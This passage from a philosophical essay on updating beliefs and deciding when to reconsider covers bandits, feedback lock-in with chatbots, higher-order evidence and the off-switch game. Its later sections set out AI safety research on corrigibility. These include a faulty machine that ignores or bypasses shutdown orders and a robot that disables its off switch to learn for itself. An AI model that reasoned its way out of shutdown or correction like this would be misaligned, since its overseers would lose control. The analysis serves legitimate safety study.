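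If she had acted on the more probable curve, she would have charged 1.33. The two curves give different chances at that price, 0.2 and 0.4, so she would soon have learnt which was right. A compromise between two hypotheses can therefore fail to produce evidence that acting on either one would have produced.

### What the best possible learner still misses

These agents consider only the next patient or customer. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, asked whether an agent who also planned for the future would always learn the truth. A two-armed bandit is a slot machine with two levers whose payout odds the player doesn't know. As Harrison and colleagues report, Rothschild showed that a seller who chooses among a limited set of prices, gives less weight to later profits, and follows the best possible policy may still never learn the true demand, and so may settle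 permanently on a worse price.

The treatment example shows why. Suppose each patient counts for 10 per cent less than the one before, as would make sense if the programme had a 10 per cent chance of closing after each patient. The new treatment has failed on its first two patients, so the trustee estimates its success rate at 1/4. Trying it on a third patient would produce an expected 0.25 fewer recoveries than using the old treatment. Even if that trial revealed the true success rate exactly, knowing it would add only about 0.016 expected recoveries for each later patient, because the new treatment is now so unlikely to be the better one. The later patients together count for nine times as much as the third, so the information would add at most 0.14 recoveries, which is less than the 0.25 lost, and she should stop. But a treatment that works 80 per cent of the time has a 4 per cent chance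 of failing on its first two patients, so even under the best policy she would give up such a treatment for good at least that often.

This mistake is worth accepting, given how little she cares about later patients. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) emphasises that the result depends on this discounting. F. P. Kelly proved in 1981 that without discounting, the corresponding rule leads to complete learning. Someone who writes a deed meant to last for centuries therefore has much more reason to keep testing rejected options than someone who expects to close the fund in three years.

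### Exploring on purpose

*Exploration* means choosing an option partly for what it will teach. If the trustee decides to give the new treatment to ten patients before comparing it with the old one, her chance of wrongly abandoning it drops from 25 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. If the new treatment helped only 20 per cent of patients, about three fewer of those ten would recover, on average, than with the old one.

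Harrison and colleagues found that a little exploration can be enough. They proved that a seller who always keeps some distance from the price at which the two curves agree learns which curve is right exponentially fast. They also designed two modified versions of the short-sighted policy whose total expected loss, compared with knowing the right curve from the start, stays below a fixed limit however many customers arrive. Both versions did so well in simulations that the researchers thought there was no practical point in looking for the exact optimum.

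Sometimes an agent needs no deliberate exploration. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out exactly when an agent that only exploits its current estimates will succeed, for any finite set of possible reward patterns. The agent succeeds if its average loss per round, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks to zero. They found that whenever such an agent succeeds, almost any other method would too, so if an agent has done well without exploring, the problem may have been easy. A little exploration is not enough when the options are nearly equally good, as in Zollman's models, and exploring is a bad idea when a single trial could do permanent harm, such as flooding a valley.

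It is less obvious how to explore when the uncertainty is about values. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that there should be "different experiments of living", so that people could find out in practice what various ways of life are worth. His own youth was one such experiment, since his father had brought him up to work for the general happiness as Jeremy Bentham understood it. At twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he wanted came about, and realised that he wouldn't. He recovered partly by reading Wordsworth, and came to think that people find happiness by aiming at something other than happiness.

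Mill's experience was evidence against a theory of how to become happy. It didn't settle whether happiness is the only thing worth having, and he went on believing a revised form of that view. Trying a way of life can correct a false picture of what it is like, and many disputes about value depend on such pictures. But while the trustee could see whether a patient recovered, someone who has tried monastic life has only her own judgement of it, which living there may have changed. She might come to love it because it is good or because she has got used to it. It would help to write down beforehand what she expects to find and to compare her impressions with those of people who left.

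### Hearing one's own opinion back

An agent can also stop getting new evidence when its sources begin to repeat its own opinions. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this is happening between people and language models. Developers train the models on what people write. People then adopt some of what the models tell them and include it in their own writing, which developers use to train the next models.

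The paper starts with a mathematical model in which a group of users tries to estimate some quantity. In each round, every user makes a measurement with some random error and tells an AI adviser her current belief. The adviser combines these reports and announces the result, which each user treats as independent evidence even though it partly consists of her own earlier report. Let λ₁ be the weight the adviser gives each report and λ₂ the weight each user gives the announcement. A weight of 1 means trusting the information as much as one's own evidence. With *n* users, each cycle of reporting and announcement multiplies the apparent amount of old evidence by *n*λ₁λ₂.

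The users almost surely end up with the right answer if this number is at most 1, and almost surely never do if it is above 1. In the second case, their new measurements add about the same amount of real evidence every round, but the old ones are counted again and their total weight grows exponentially, so the group becomes more and more certain of a figure that contains its early errors. With 100 users, weights just over 0.1 are enough to push the number above 1. Qiu and colleagues note that people may give less weight to a source that speaks for a larger group, which would make it harder for the number to exceed 1.

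Next, they had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people with opinions from an internet debating forum. In each round, these agents consulted an "authority", played by the same model, that had seen and summarised all their opinions. On all four topics tested, the group ended up near one extreme. On whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by staying on the Supreme Court, the average opinion moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the agents had instructions to update according to how far they trusted the authority, and they received no new evidence about the topic. So the experiment mainly shows that such a loop can produce agreement, which the mathematics already suggested.

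The real-world data come from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the concepts in the users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety declined over time among users of GPT-4 but increased among users of GPT-3.5. They also checked whether the trend bent suddenly downward when a new version of a model replaced an old one. On their main measure it did at all three replacements, though the other measures gave mixed results for one of them. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

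Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. The narrower range of topics may also reflect people learning what a chatbot is good for, rather than a narrowing of their beliefs. The mathematical model still supports a useful habit. If the trustee publishes the case for A every year and then finds a chatbot, a consultant and two younger foundations agreeing with her, she should ask how much of this agreement came from her reports.

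### When the right hypothesis is missing

Even plentiful evidence will not lead the trustee to an account she hasn't considered. Bayes' rule multiplies her old credence, so if that is zero, it stays at zero.

The credences she does have may become badly misleading. Suppose she puts 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B, leaving nothing for any other account. She then meets a series of judgements that would be very surprising on either account, with a probability of 0.001 if A is right and 0.00001 if B is. Her credence in A becomes 0.0006 / (0.0006 + 0.000004), or about 0.993. She is now almost certain of A because of evidence that should have made her doubt both accounts.

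Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, describes the general problem: what a model leaves out does not widen its error bars but is simply absent from them. One of Fauriat's examples is the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had not given enough prominence to how the rubber seals would behave in temperatures colder than those covered by their data. Another is the financial models used before 2008, which left out the possibility that mortgages in different parts of the country would fail together. (Fauriat used a language model to write the essay's prose and states this at the start.)

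The philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony proposed reserving some credence for the catch-all. The trustee usually does this, assigning 0.6 to A, 0.3 to B and 0.1 to the catch-all. But Bayes' rule also requires the catch-all's *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if the catch-all is true. Wesley Salmon thought it hopeless to try to determine this likelihood, because doing so would mean predicting the future course of science.

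Suppose some new evidence has a probability of 0.2 on A, 0.1 on B, and an unknown *x* on the catch-all. Her new credence in A is

0.12 / (0.12 + 0.03 + 0.1*x*),

which could be anything from 0.48, if *x* is 1, to 0.8, if *x* is 0. A is four times as probable as B in either case. So she can ignore the catch-all if she only wants to compare A with B, but she can't ignore it when an action requires a credence of, say, 0.7 in A.

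If someone then formulates a promising new account, she can give it part of the catch-all's credence, though Bayes' rule doesn't determine how much. She also has to check how well the new account would have explained the judgements that raised her credence in A and B. Shimony thought that any seriously proposed hypothesis should get enough credence to have a chance of beating its rivals, which seems a sensible minimum.

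How much probability to reserve for the catch-all depends partly on how often people have missed good explanations before. The bad-lot argument relies on the possibility that they have. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher P. Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly missed them. Darwin, for example, explained heredity by supposing that every part of the body throws off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs. According to Stanford, he never considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material, although his evidence fitted that idea just as well. Stanford concludes that today's theories probably also have rivals that scientists haven't conceived of.

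Critics reply that there are now far more scientists and that they search more systematically. This may be a good reply for chemistry, but it is less convincing for accounts of value, because people are still producing new ones. Most of the rival theories about how to compare populations of different sizes, for instance, are less than sixty years old. A list the trustee made in 1960 would have lacked nearly all of them, so a catch-all of 0.1 may well be too small.

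### Checking a model without a rival

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi recommend a way to detect a missing hypothesis without needing a likelihood for the catch-all. In *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013), they argue that a good statistician uses Bayes' rule within a model, then checks the model as a whole by simulating new data from the fitted model and comparing them with the real data. If the two look very different, something in the model is wrong, and she starts looking for a better one.

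Suppose someone assumes that a coin has a fixed chance of landing heads and that each toss is independent. She tosses it twenty times, and heads and tails alternate perfectly. Using Bayes' rule, she concludes with fair confidence that the coin is about even. But if she simulates sequences of twenty tosses under her assumptions, she will hardly ever see one like hers, because the probability of perfect alternation is at most one in 524,288, whatever the coin's bias. She can tell that her assumptions are wrong without having any idea what makes the coin alternate.

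A strict Bayesian may object that every particular sequence of twenty tosses is improbable, so improbability is no reason to reject a model unless some rival makes the data more likely. This is right about rejecting the model for good, but the check only has to give her a reason to look for a rival. Alternation is worth checking for because people can easily imagine processes that would cause it. Fauriat would add that she can check only for patterns that occur to her. Someone who never thought that the order of tosses could matter would count ten heads and see no problem with the model.

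The trustee can't simulate moral judgements, but before she judges a new set of cases, she can write down what each account implies about them. She could perhaps ask a friend to choose the cases. If A gets a few wrong that B gets right, she should shift some credence to B. If all her accounts fail on the same cases, she should raise her credence in the catch-all, even though she can't calculate by how much. The cases should be new because anyone can adjust a principle until it fits the old ones.

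### Evidence that one has reasoned badly

Now suppose the right account is on the list and the evidence is good, but the trustee has made a mistake in her reasoning. A friend who has read her work for years tells her that arguments like her latest one usually turn out to be flawed, though he can't find a flaw in this one. Her original reasons for the conclusion are *first-order evidence*, which concerns the question itself, while his warning is *higher-order evidence*, which concerns whether she reasoned well about it.

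If she accepts the warning and still believes the conclusion, she holds a belief that she thinks her evidence doesn't justify. Philosophers call this *epistemic akrasia*, by analogy with akrasia, which is acting against one's own better judgement. It looks like a plain failure, and an obvious cure would be to always drop any conclusion one judges unjustified.

Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, argues that this rule can make an agent worse at correcting its mistakes. Philosophers who agree that akrasia is irrational still disagree about which of the two beliefs the agent should give up. Some think that even a misleading warning removes the justification for the conclusion. Michael Titelbaum thinks that if the original reasoning was sound, the agent should give up the self-criticism. Others think the agent can keep both. But the veto can also be defended on practical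 grounds, because if warnings are usually right and the agent can't tell which ones are wrong, it does better by obeying them all.

Agolli tests this defence on 1,000 imaginary cases in which a reliable evaluator has warned an AI agent about a conclusion. The warning is right in 900 cases and wrong in 100, where the reasoning was sound. The agent gains a point for each sound conclusion it keeps and loses a point for each unsound one. If it can't tell sound conclusions from unsound ones, it scores 0 by dropping them all and −800 by keeping them all, so it should obey the warnings.

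Suppose the process that decides which conclusions to keep can use an internal signal, such as a measure of confidence, that is present in 95 per cent of the sound cases and 5 per cent of the unsound ones. The agent's self-assessment, which judges whether its conclusions are justified, can't use this signal but has a weaker check of its own.

| Rule | Sound conclusions kept | Unsound conclusions kept | Score |
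|---|---|---|---|
| Drop every conclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep every conclusion | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keep a conclusion if the signal is present | 95 | 45 | 50 |
| The same, but self-assessment has a veto | 38 | 1 | 37 |

The self-assessment's veto makes a difference only in the 101 cases where the agent would otherwise have kept a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects. The self-assessment is wrong in 57 of those, although it is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases overall. The signal has already removed most of the unsound conclusions, so those that only the self-assessment rejects are mostly sound.

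The result holds only if the signal is more than nine times as likely to appear in sound cases as in unsound ones, because nine in ten warnings are right. If it appeared in 80 per cent of sound cases and 10 per cent of unsound ones, the agent would keep 80 sound conclusions and 90 unsound ones. Its score would be −10, which is worse than if it had dropped everything.

Agolli doesn't claim that any existing system works like this. The closest evidence comes from studies of language models. Orgad and colleagues (2025), for example, trained a simple program to detect a model's errors from its internal states. On one set of questions the program scored 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.74. But a model can give a correct answer for bad reasons, and Agolli knows of no study that has measured whether a signal like this from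 a model's internal states tracks good reasoning. Other researchers have found that when language models review their answers without outside help, they turn right answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse. This at least counts against assuming that more self-criticism is always better.

The self-assessment is still useful without a veto. Among the conclusions that the agent keeps, 44 of the 101 that fail the self-assessment are unsound, compared with one of the 39 that pass. Suppose, as before, that the agent gains a point for each sound conclusion it reports and loses a point for each unsound one. Reporting all 101 that failed would score 57 − 44 = 13. Checking each of them first, at 0.2 points per check, and reporting only the sound ones would score 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. Agolli therefore proposes that self-criticism should prompt a closer look, and should be able to force a withdrawal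 only if there is evidence that such withdrawals improve the agent's record.

Rewarding an agent whenever its conclusions and its self-assessment agree would be no substitute for criticism. The agent could earn the reward by learning to approve of whatever it already believes, which would make the self-assessment useless.

The trustee probably has no signal as good as the one in the example, or at least can't know that she does. She should take her friend's warning more seriously than Agolli's agent would, and lower her credence in the conclusion. But she should check the argument again before discarding it, perhaps by asking someone else to reconstruct it from the same premises. In the meantime, the warning is a good reason not to sign the deed, even if she still thinks the argument is sound.

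### Rebuilding at sea

The trustee needs a method to check whether her self-criticism is reliable, and she can then ask whether that method is reliable. Using the method to judge itself is circular, and using another method raises the same question about that one. Fauriat argues that no higher-level procedure ends this regress, because any such procedure has its own assumptions.

The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people in this position to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never bring it into dry dock. They can replace any plank as long as they stand on the others. In the same way, a person can question any of her beliefs or methods while relying for the moment on the rest. She can find and correct particular errors this way, though she never gets a guarantee that the whole is sound.

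This answers someone who thinks that criticism is pointless without foundations. It doesn't answer the worry that all our beliefs share the same flaw, in which case each revision would look fine to the people making it. Testing a method by its own standards can still be informative, though, because the method can fail. For example, someone who trusts whatever has worked before may find that this policy has a poor record. The trustee compares principles with her judgements about cases, and she can use a small part of that method to examine another part. If she goes through the same cases in a different order and gives different answers, she will have found a fault by a standard she already accepts. Experiments have found such order effects in the judgements of professional philosophers.

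Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, sets out a similar aim for machines in *Learning Normativity* (2020). People learn to use words correctly even though no teacher or dictionary is infallible. Demski wants AI systems that could learn values in this way, treating any piece of feedback as possibly mistaken. People should be able to correct such a system's conclusions, how it interprets their corrections, and how it reasons about both. These levels of correction could continue forever, so he suggests that what a system learns at one level should carry over to all the others.

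His proposal is a research agenda, and it leaves open the hard question of how much a system should be willing to revise. A system that will revise anything may give up a good standard because someone argued cleverly against it. But if it has rules about which corrections to take seriously, those rules might be wrong, and it would then misread the corrections meant to fix them.

### Agents that say what would prove them wrong

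An agent's model of the world is easier to criticize if the agent states in advance what would count against it. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of falsifiability among the conditions for trusting AI systems that produce knowledge. Two experiments from October 2026 provide some evidence of its effects.

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that keeps a language model unchanged and stores what it learns about its surroundings in a separate list of hypotheses. Each has the form "if this condition holds and I do this, that will happen". Before running an experiment, the system specifies which results would support the hypothesis and which would refute it. A hypothesis can guide plans only after it has passed enough tests in different episodes and with different objects, and the event that suggested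 it is never enough by itself. When a counterexample turns up, the system narrows the hypothesis to the conditions under which it still holds, suspends it, or discards it.

One test had 40 small puzzles in which the agent had to find the key that opened a door. After the twentieth puzzle, a different key began to work, and nobody told the agent. On the version with the largest change in results, the system solved 62 per cent of puzzles before the switch and 95 per cent after it, while an otherwise matched agent that could not use learnt rules solved none. Wang and colleagues had used those puzzles while developing the system, but on new ones it still solved about 70 per cent, against 1 per cent for the matched agent. When they prevented the system from running experiments, it did no better than the matched agent, because it never collected enough independent evidence to trust the important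 rules.

With one language model, the system succeeded at 66 per cent of household tasks in a text-based game, compared with 43 per cent for the matched agent. Its advantage was smaller when both could also look up what had happened in earlier tasks. In a simulated laboratory where it had to discover a numerical law, it completed ten of twelve easier problems and seven of twelve harder ones, while the rival systems completed none.

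These are large improvements, but the comparisons are between whole systems, so it is hard to say how much comes from stating in advance what would refute a hypothesis. The environments were also mostly predictable, and a mistaken experiment wasted only a few moves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that noisy settings would need statistical tests, and that settings where experiments can do permanent harm would need limits on risk or human approval. Most importantly, the researchers supplied the form that every hypothesis had to take.

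In *ULTRADISCOVERY*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made the agents find that form for themselves. Their simulated world has five areas, each with its own instruments. Agents first learn a theory that every visible object is a separate individual that works at its own rate. This theory is exactly right about the first few cases and then begins to fail. In fact, several objects in different places can be a single hidden individual that acts through them in turn. An agent has 200 actions to investigate and must then predict the result of an intervention it has never seen.

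Eleven language models played this game. In episodes where Li and colleagues didn't reveal the hidden structure, the models gave up the claim that each object is a separate individual 46 per cent of the time on average, but never proposed that objects might share a hidden identity. Two more advanced systems, run with their makers' own software, got further. One of them, Claude Fable 5.1, redescribed the world in better terms in five of eight such episodes, but neither proposed the hidden identity. No system predicted all the results correctly within 200 actions.

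Li and colleagues also gave five of the models a procedure for seeking refutations. The agent had to keep several rival explanations and write down what each predicted. Its next test was then assessed by which explanations it could rule out. Episodes in which the agent never intervened in the world fell from 18 of 39 to 5 of 39. But the procedure added only about a quarter of a finding per episode, out of a possible 18, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

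This is only one artificial world, and nobody has measured how people would do in it. The scoring would also have missed any idea an agent had but didn't write down. Still, the results fit what the catch-all would predict. An agent can learn from tests that its theory is wrong, and EvoBelief's rules recovered quickly because the replacement was a kind of hypothesis the system could already write. If the trustee found that her accounts kept failing on new cases, she would be in the position of Li's agents, with good reason to doubt everything on her list and no procedure for producing what is missing from it.

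## When to reconsider and when to accept correction

Testing A takes time that the trustee could spend acting on it. If she reopened the question of value every morning, she would never finish a grant, and no clinic would hire a nurse based on her promises. But testing A would be pointless if she never reopened the question. So she needs a way to decide when to reconsider, and when to stop because someone else objects.

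### Why plans should resist second thoughts

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman argued that intentions are useful because people don't keep reconsidering them. A woman can want a holiday in Wales and a holiday in Spain all year without doing anything about either. Once she intends to go to Wales in June, she stops comparing the two, looks up trains, and turns down conflicting invitations. Her friends can also plan around her trip. Bratman argued that people need such intentions because they have little time to deliberate and have to coordinate with one another and with their own later selves.

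The intention doesn't give her an extra reason to go to Wales. If it did, she could make any foolish plan reasonable just by adopting it, which Bratman calls bootstrapping. He assesses people's habits of reconsidering by how well they work in the long run. A good habit will sometimes keep her on a plan that a fresh look would have overturned. But if she does look again and finds that Spain is better, even counting the trouble of changing her tickets, her old intention is no reason to go to Wales. Similarly, the trustee's decision last year to fund A's purposes is no evidence for A.

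The philosopher Richard Holton uses the term "resolutions" for intentions that people form to withstand later temptation. Suppose a man resolves in the evening to run before work. Holton thinks temptation often works by changing people's judgement, so at six in the morning the man may sincerely believe that rest would do him more good. If he reopens the question then, he will probably stay in bed. On Holton's view, it is reasonable not to reconsider a resolution when faced with the inclinations it was meant to overcome, or when one's judgement is likely to be worse than when one made it. It is reasonable to reconsider when circumstances have changed so much that the resolution no longer serves its purpose, for example if the man has sprained his ankle.

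If the trustee resolves to fund A's purposes for three years, boredom with the paperwork is a temptation, like the warm bed. A new argument for B is harder to classify. If she treats it as a temptation too, her resolution turns into lock-in. But she can study the argument and change her credence in A without moving this year's grants, so the resolution can apply only to how she spends the money.

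### How often to look again

She can estimate how often to reopen a question. Suppose that there is a yearly chance *r* of something happening that makes her plan wrong, that a wrong plan loses *L* a year, and that she finds out only by holding a review, which costs *k*. If she holds one every *T* years, the reviews cost *k*/*T* a year. Each time the plan goes wrong, she stays on it for about *T*/2 years, which costs about *rLT*/2 a year on average. The total is lowest when

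*T* = √(2*k* / (*rL*)).

Suppose that checking a clinic takes 1 unit of work, that a clinic has a 20 per cent chance of going wrong each year, and that a failing clinic loses the equivalent of 10 units a year. Then *T* is √(2/2) = 1, so she should check it every year. Reviewing A perhaps takes four times as much work, and the chance that an argument overturning it will appear in a given year may be only 5 per cent. If the yearly loss is the same, *T* is √(8/0.5) = 4, so she should review A every four years.

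This is only a rough guide. It assumes that a review always finds the problem, that problems are rare compared with reviews, and that nothing alerts her between reviews. An agent that does get alerts can do much better.

### Bold and cautious agents

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) compared policies for when an agent should reconsider its plan. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulation that Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette designed. An agent moves around a grid with obstacles and scores points by reaching holes, which appear at random and later disappear. It plans a route to a hole and follows it. The most cautious agent replanned after every step, another after four steps, and a bold one only when it finished its plan. Kinny and Georgeff also varied how long planning took and how fast the world changed.

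Bold agents did better when planning took a long time and the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent much of their time working out routes that hadn't changed. When the world changed quickly, bold agents kept walking towards holes that were no longer there. But a bold agent with one extra rule, to replan whenever its target vanished, beat the more cautious agents throughout, because it avoided these wasted steps without spending time on replanning while its target was still there.

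These agents knew the current state of the grid perfectly, so they noticed at once when a hole disappeared. Martijn Schut and Michael Wooldridge repeated the comparison in 2000 and also varied how much of the grid an agent could see and how reliably its moves worked. They too found that different environments call for different policies. In later work with Simon Parsons, they made reconsidering one of the options the agent chose between, given its uncertain information about the world. This agent outperformed agents that used earlier methods.

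The trustee can copy the bold agent when she deals with clinics, because she will hear if one closes. She will get no such news if A is wrong, so she can choose in advance some signals that would lead her to review A immediately instead of waiting for the fourth year. For example, A might fail on several of the new cases she has written predictions for, or a long-standing defender of A might give it up and explain why. The simulations support this approach only by analogy, since no Tileworld agent had to consider whether reaching holes was worthwhile.

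### Settling early

*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) studies how language-model agents settle on a course of action. The main agent ran on Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model that newer ones have long surpassed. The agent answered questions by repeatedly writing down a thought, searching for or retrieving a document, and reading the result. It attempted 100 questions, half easy and half hard, ten times each.

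Mehta and Datta compared the model's internal states (the lists of numbers it computes while working) after the fourth step across runs of the same question. The more similar these states were, the less the runs varied in length. The correlation was −0.35, where 0 means no linear relation and −1 means a perfect inverse one. Two other models and a second set of questions showed the same general pattern.

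Much of this arose because runs that had found the same documents tended to have similar internal states and to behave similarly afterwards. The association disappeared once Mehta and Datta controlled for overlap in the text the runs had read. It was also confined to the easy questions, where the correlation was −0.57, compared with −0.02 for the hard ones.

Similar internal states did not mean that the answer was right. Average similarity was 0.903 for the 62 questions the agent usually got right and 0.932 for 21 questions on which most runs agreed on an answer but hardly any run was correct. This difference could easily be due to chance.

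Mehta and Datta then tried instructing the agent, at the third step, to commit to a reasoning strategy before continuing. Run length varied 28 per cent less than when they inserted neutral text with the same number of tokens. Accuracy was about the same, at 90.8 per cent with the instruction and 90.2 per cent with the neutral text. Compared with adding no text, the reduction in variation was only 15 per cent, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They don't recommend the instruction for general use, because it can reinforce a wrong interpretation.

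The study doesn't test whether an agent ignores evidence that should have changed its mind, which is what would make its commitment premature. It compares separate runs, and the agent is never corrected during one. It does show that consistency is a poor substitute for checking. Three incomplete runs were enough to predict fairly well which questions the agent would handle consistently (a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance), so a developer could send the inconsistent ones for more research, but someone would still have to check the answers to the consistent ones.

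### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model of a robot and a person to examine whether an agent has a reason to let someone else check its plans. The robot can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot aims to do what is good for the person, but it isn't certain what that is.

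Suppose the action is worth +10 if it is good for her and −10 if it isn't, and the robot's credence that it is good is 0.6. Acting at once then has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for her decision and she always judges correctly, only a good action goes ahead, so waiting has an expected value of 6 and the robot should leave its off switch working. The extra 4 is the value of the information in her decision, just as being able to stop was worth 4 to the trustee.

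Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfect judge's decision is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, whatever it believes about the action's value, and is strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. Both results depend on the person's choice being evidence about the action. If the robot treated being switched off as a random event, it would have no reason to allow it.

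Real judges make mistakes. If the person is wrong with probability *e*, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*,

which is more than 2 as long as *e* is below 0.4. If the robot's credence is *c*, acting is worth 20*c* − 10 and waiting is worth 10*c* − 10*e*, so waiting is better than acting when *e* is less than 1 − *c*. In other words, the robot should wait if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is.

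| Robot's credence that the action is good | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting at once | 2 | 6 | 8 | 9.8 | 10 |
| Waiting for a perfect judge | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9.9 | 10 |
| Waiting for a judge who errs 5 per cent of the time | 5.5 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 9.5 |

As the robot's credence approaches 1, the benefit of waiting for a perfect judge approaches zero. If the judge errs 5 per cent of the time, the robot does better to ignore her once its credence is above 0.95. Ignoring the human is sometimes right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

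Higher stakes can make waiting the better choice again. If the robot's credence is 0.99 and the judge errs 5 per cent of the time, waiting is still better if a bad action would lose more than about 52 and a good one would gain 10. The judge may also be more careful when more is at stake. In the model of human error that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, someone who is wrong 12 per cent of the time when 10 is at stake would be wrong 45 per cent of the time when 1 is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

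In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot did the most good when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Designing the robot to be more uncertain than that made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

### What the agent was never unsure about

The robot's reason to wait comes from its own doubts, so it may have no reason to wait if it is wrong about something it doesn't doubt. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example with a 10 per cent chance that programmers have made a sign error. A machine can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path. The risky path is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on a fact about the person's preferences that only she knows. A machine with the sign error estimates that the risky path is worth either 2 or 54.

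A faulty machine will take the risky path whatever anyone tells it. An order to shut down might change its credences in the two possibilities, but the risky path looks better than stopping under either one. The −50 outcome happens 5 per cent of the time, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the people in charge lose on average whatever orders they give.

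The trustee could be in a similar position. If every account on her list were a version of A, an adviser's objection might move her from one version to another but could never make her stop funding A's purposes.

Carey finds that it helps to build the machine to obey a shutdown order without weighing it. The person can then tell it to take the safe path, and shut it down if it takes the risky one. A sound machine earns 1 and a faulty one 0, for an average of 0.9. But if a faulty machine can bypass the point where the person can give the order, it will, and the losses return. Rewarding the machine for shutting down doesn't solve this. A large reward makes sound machines shut down too. If the reward exactly offsets what the machine would lose by stopping, it fails as soon as the machine can gain even slightly by avoiding the button.

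A shutdown button is meant to work when everything else has failed. Carey therefore argues that it should depend on as little as possible, perhaps one small module that engineers have verified, rather than on the machine's whole model of human values being correct.

### Learning enough to stop asking

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has raised a related objection called *fully updated deference*. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but isn't sure what that colour is. This AI would have a reason to ask people about the colour, but no reason to let them stop it from making paperclips.

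The objection also applies to doubts the agent does have. Suppose the robot with a credence of 0.6 could find out whether the action is good by studying how people behave. It could then disable its off switch, learn the answer, and act only if the action is good. This plan is worth 6, as much as waiting for a perfect judge and more than waiting for one who makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In their game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what is good for her. A robot that expects to learn more later would have a reason to resist being switched off now.

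Defenders of the approach reply that this does no harm if the truth is among the hypotheses the robot considers. Once the robot has learnt enough, it will do what is good for people, and nobody will need to stop it. On this view, the only danger is that the list of hypotheses leaves out the truth, as in Carey's example. This seems right, but a list of accounts of value is normally incomplete, which is why the trustee keeps a catch-all. A robot that learns what people value from their behaviour has the same problem. Giving the robot doubts that no observation could resolve doesn't help, since it would average over the possibilities and act on the result.

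Some defenders claim only that uncertainty can give machines a reason to accept correction while they still have a lot to learn about what people want, and that this could leave time to find better solutions.

### When each side knows something different

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In one example, a woman wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code for deleting the files is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely. Running old code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while running new code is worth −5 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. Not running the code is worth 0.

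If the assistant always asks for permission, she should refuse on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is 2, which gives an expected value of 1. They do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. She still agrees only on version 2.0, and the expected value rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4. So an assistant that shares her goals completely, and knows that she is perfectly rational, will sometimes act without asking her.

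Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer to the person without loss if she knows everything relevant that it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that she knows. Surprisingly, they also show that giving her more information, or the assistant less, can make it defer less often. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can have the same effect. But if one of them can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely decide alone.

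In the file example, the woman benefits when the assistant bypasses her. But if she saw only that it had run code without asking, she couldn't tell the assistant from one of Carey's faulty machines. She might reasonably prefer an assistant that always asks, even at the loss of 3/4.

### Accepting correction while confident

In all these models, whether an agent accepts correction depends on its own estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. *Claude's Constitution*, announced in January 2026, describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and it does not set this condition. Anthropic asks Claude to give the highest priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development, ahead of acting ethically more broadly. In the June 2026 text, this priority applies "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning".

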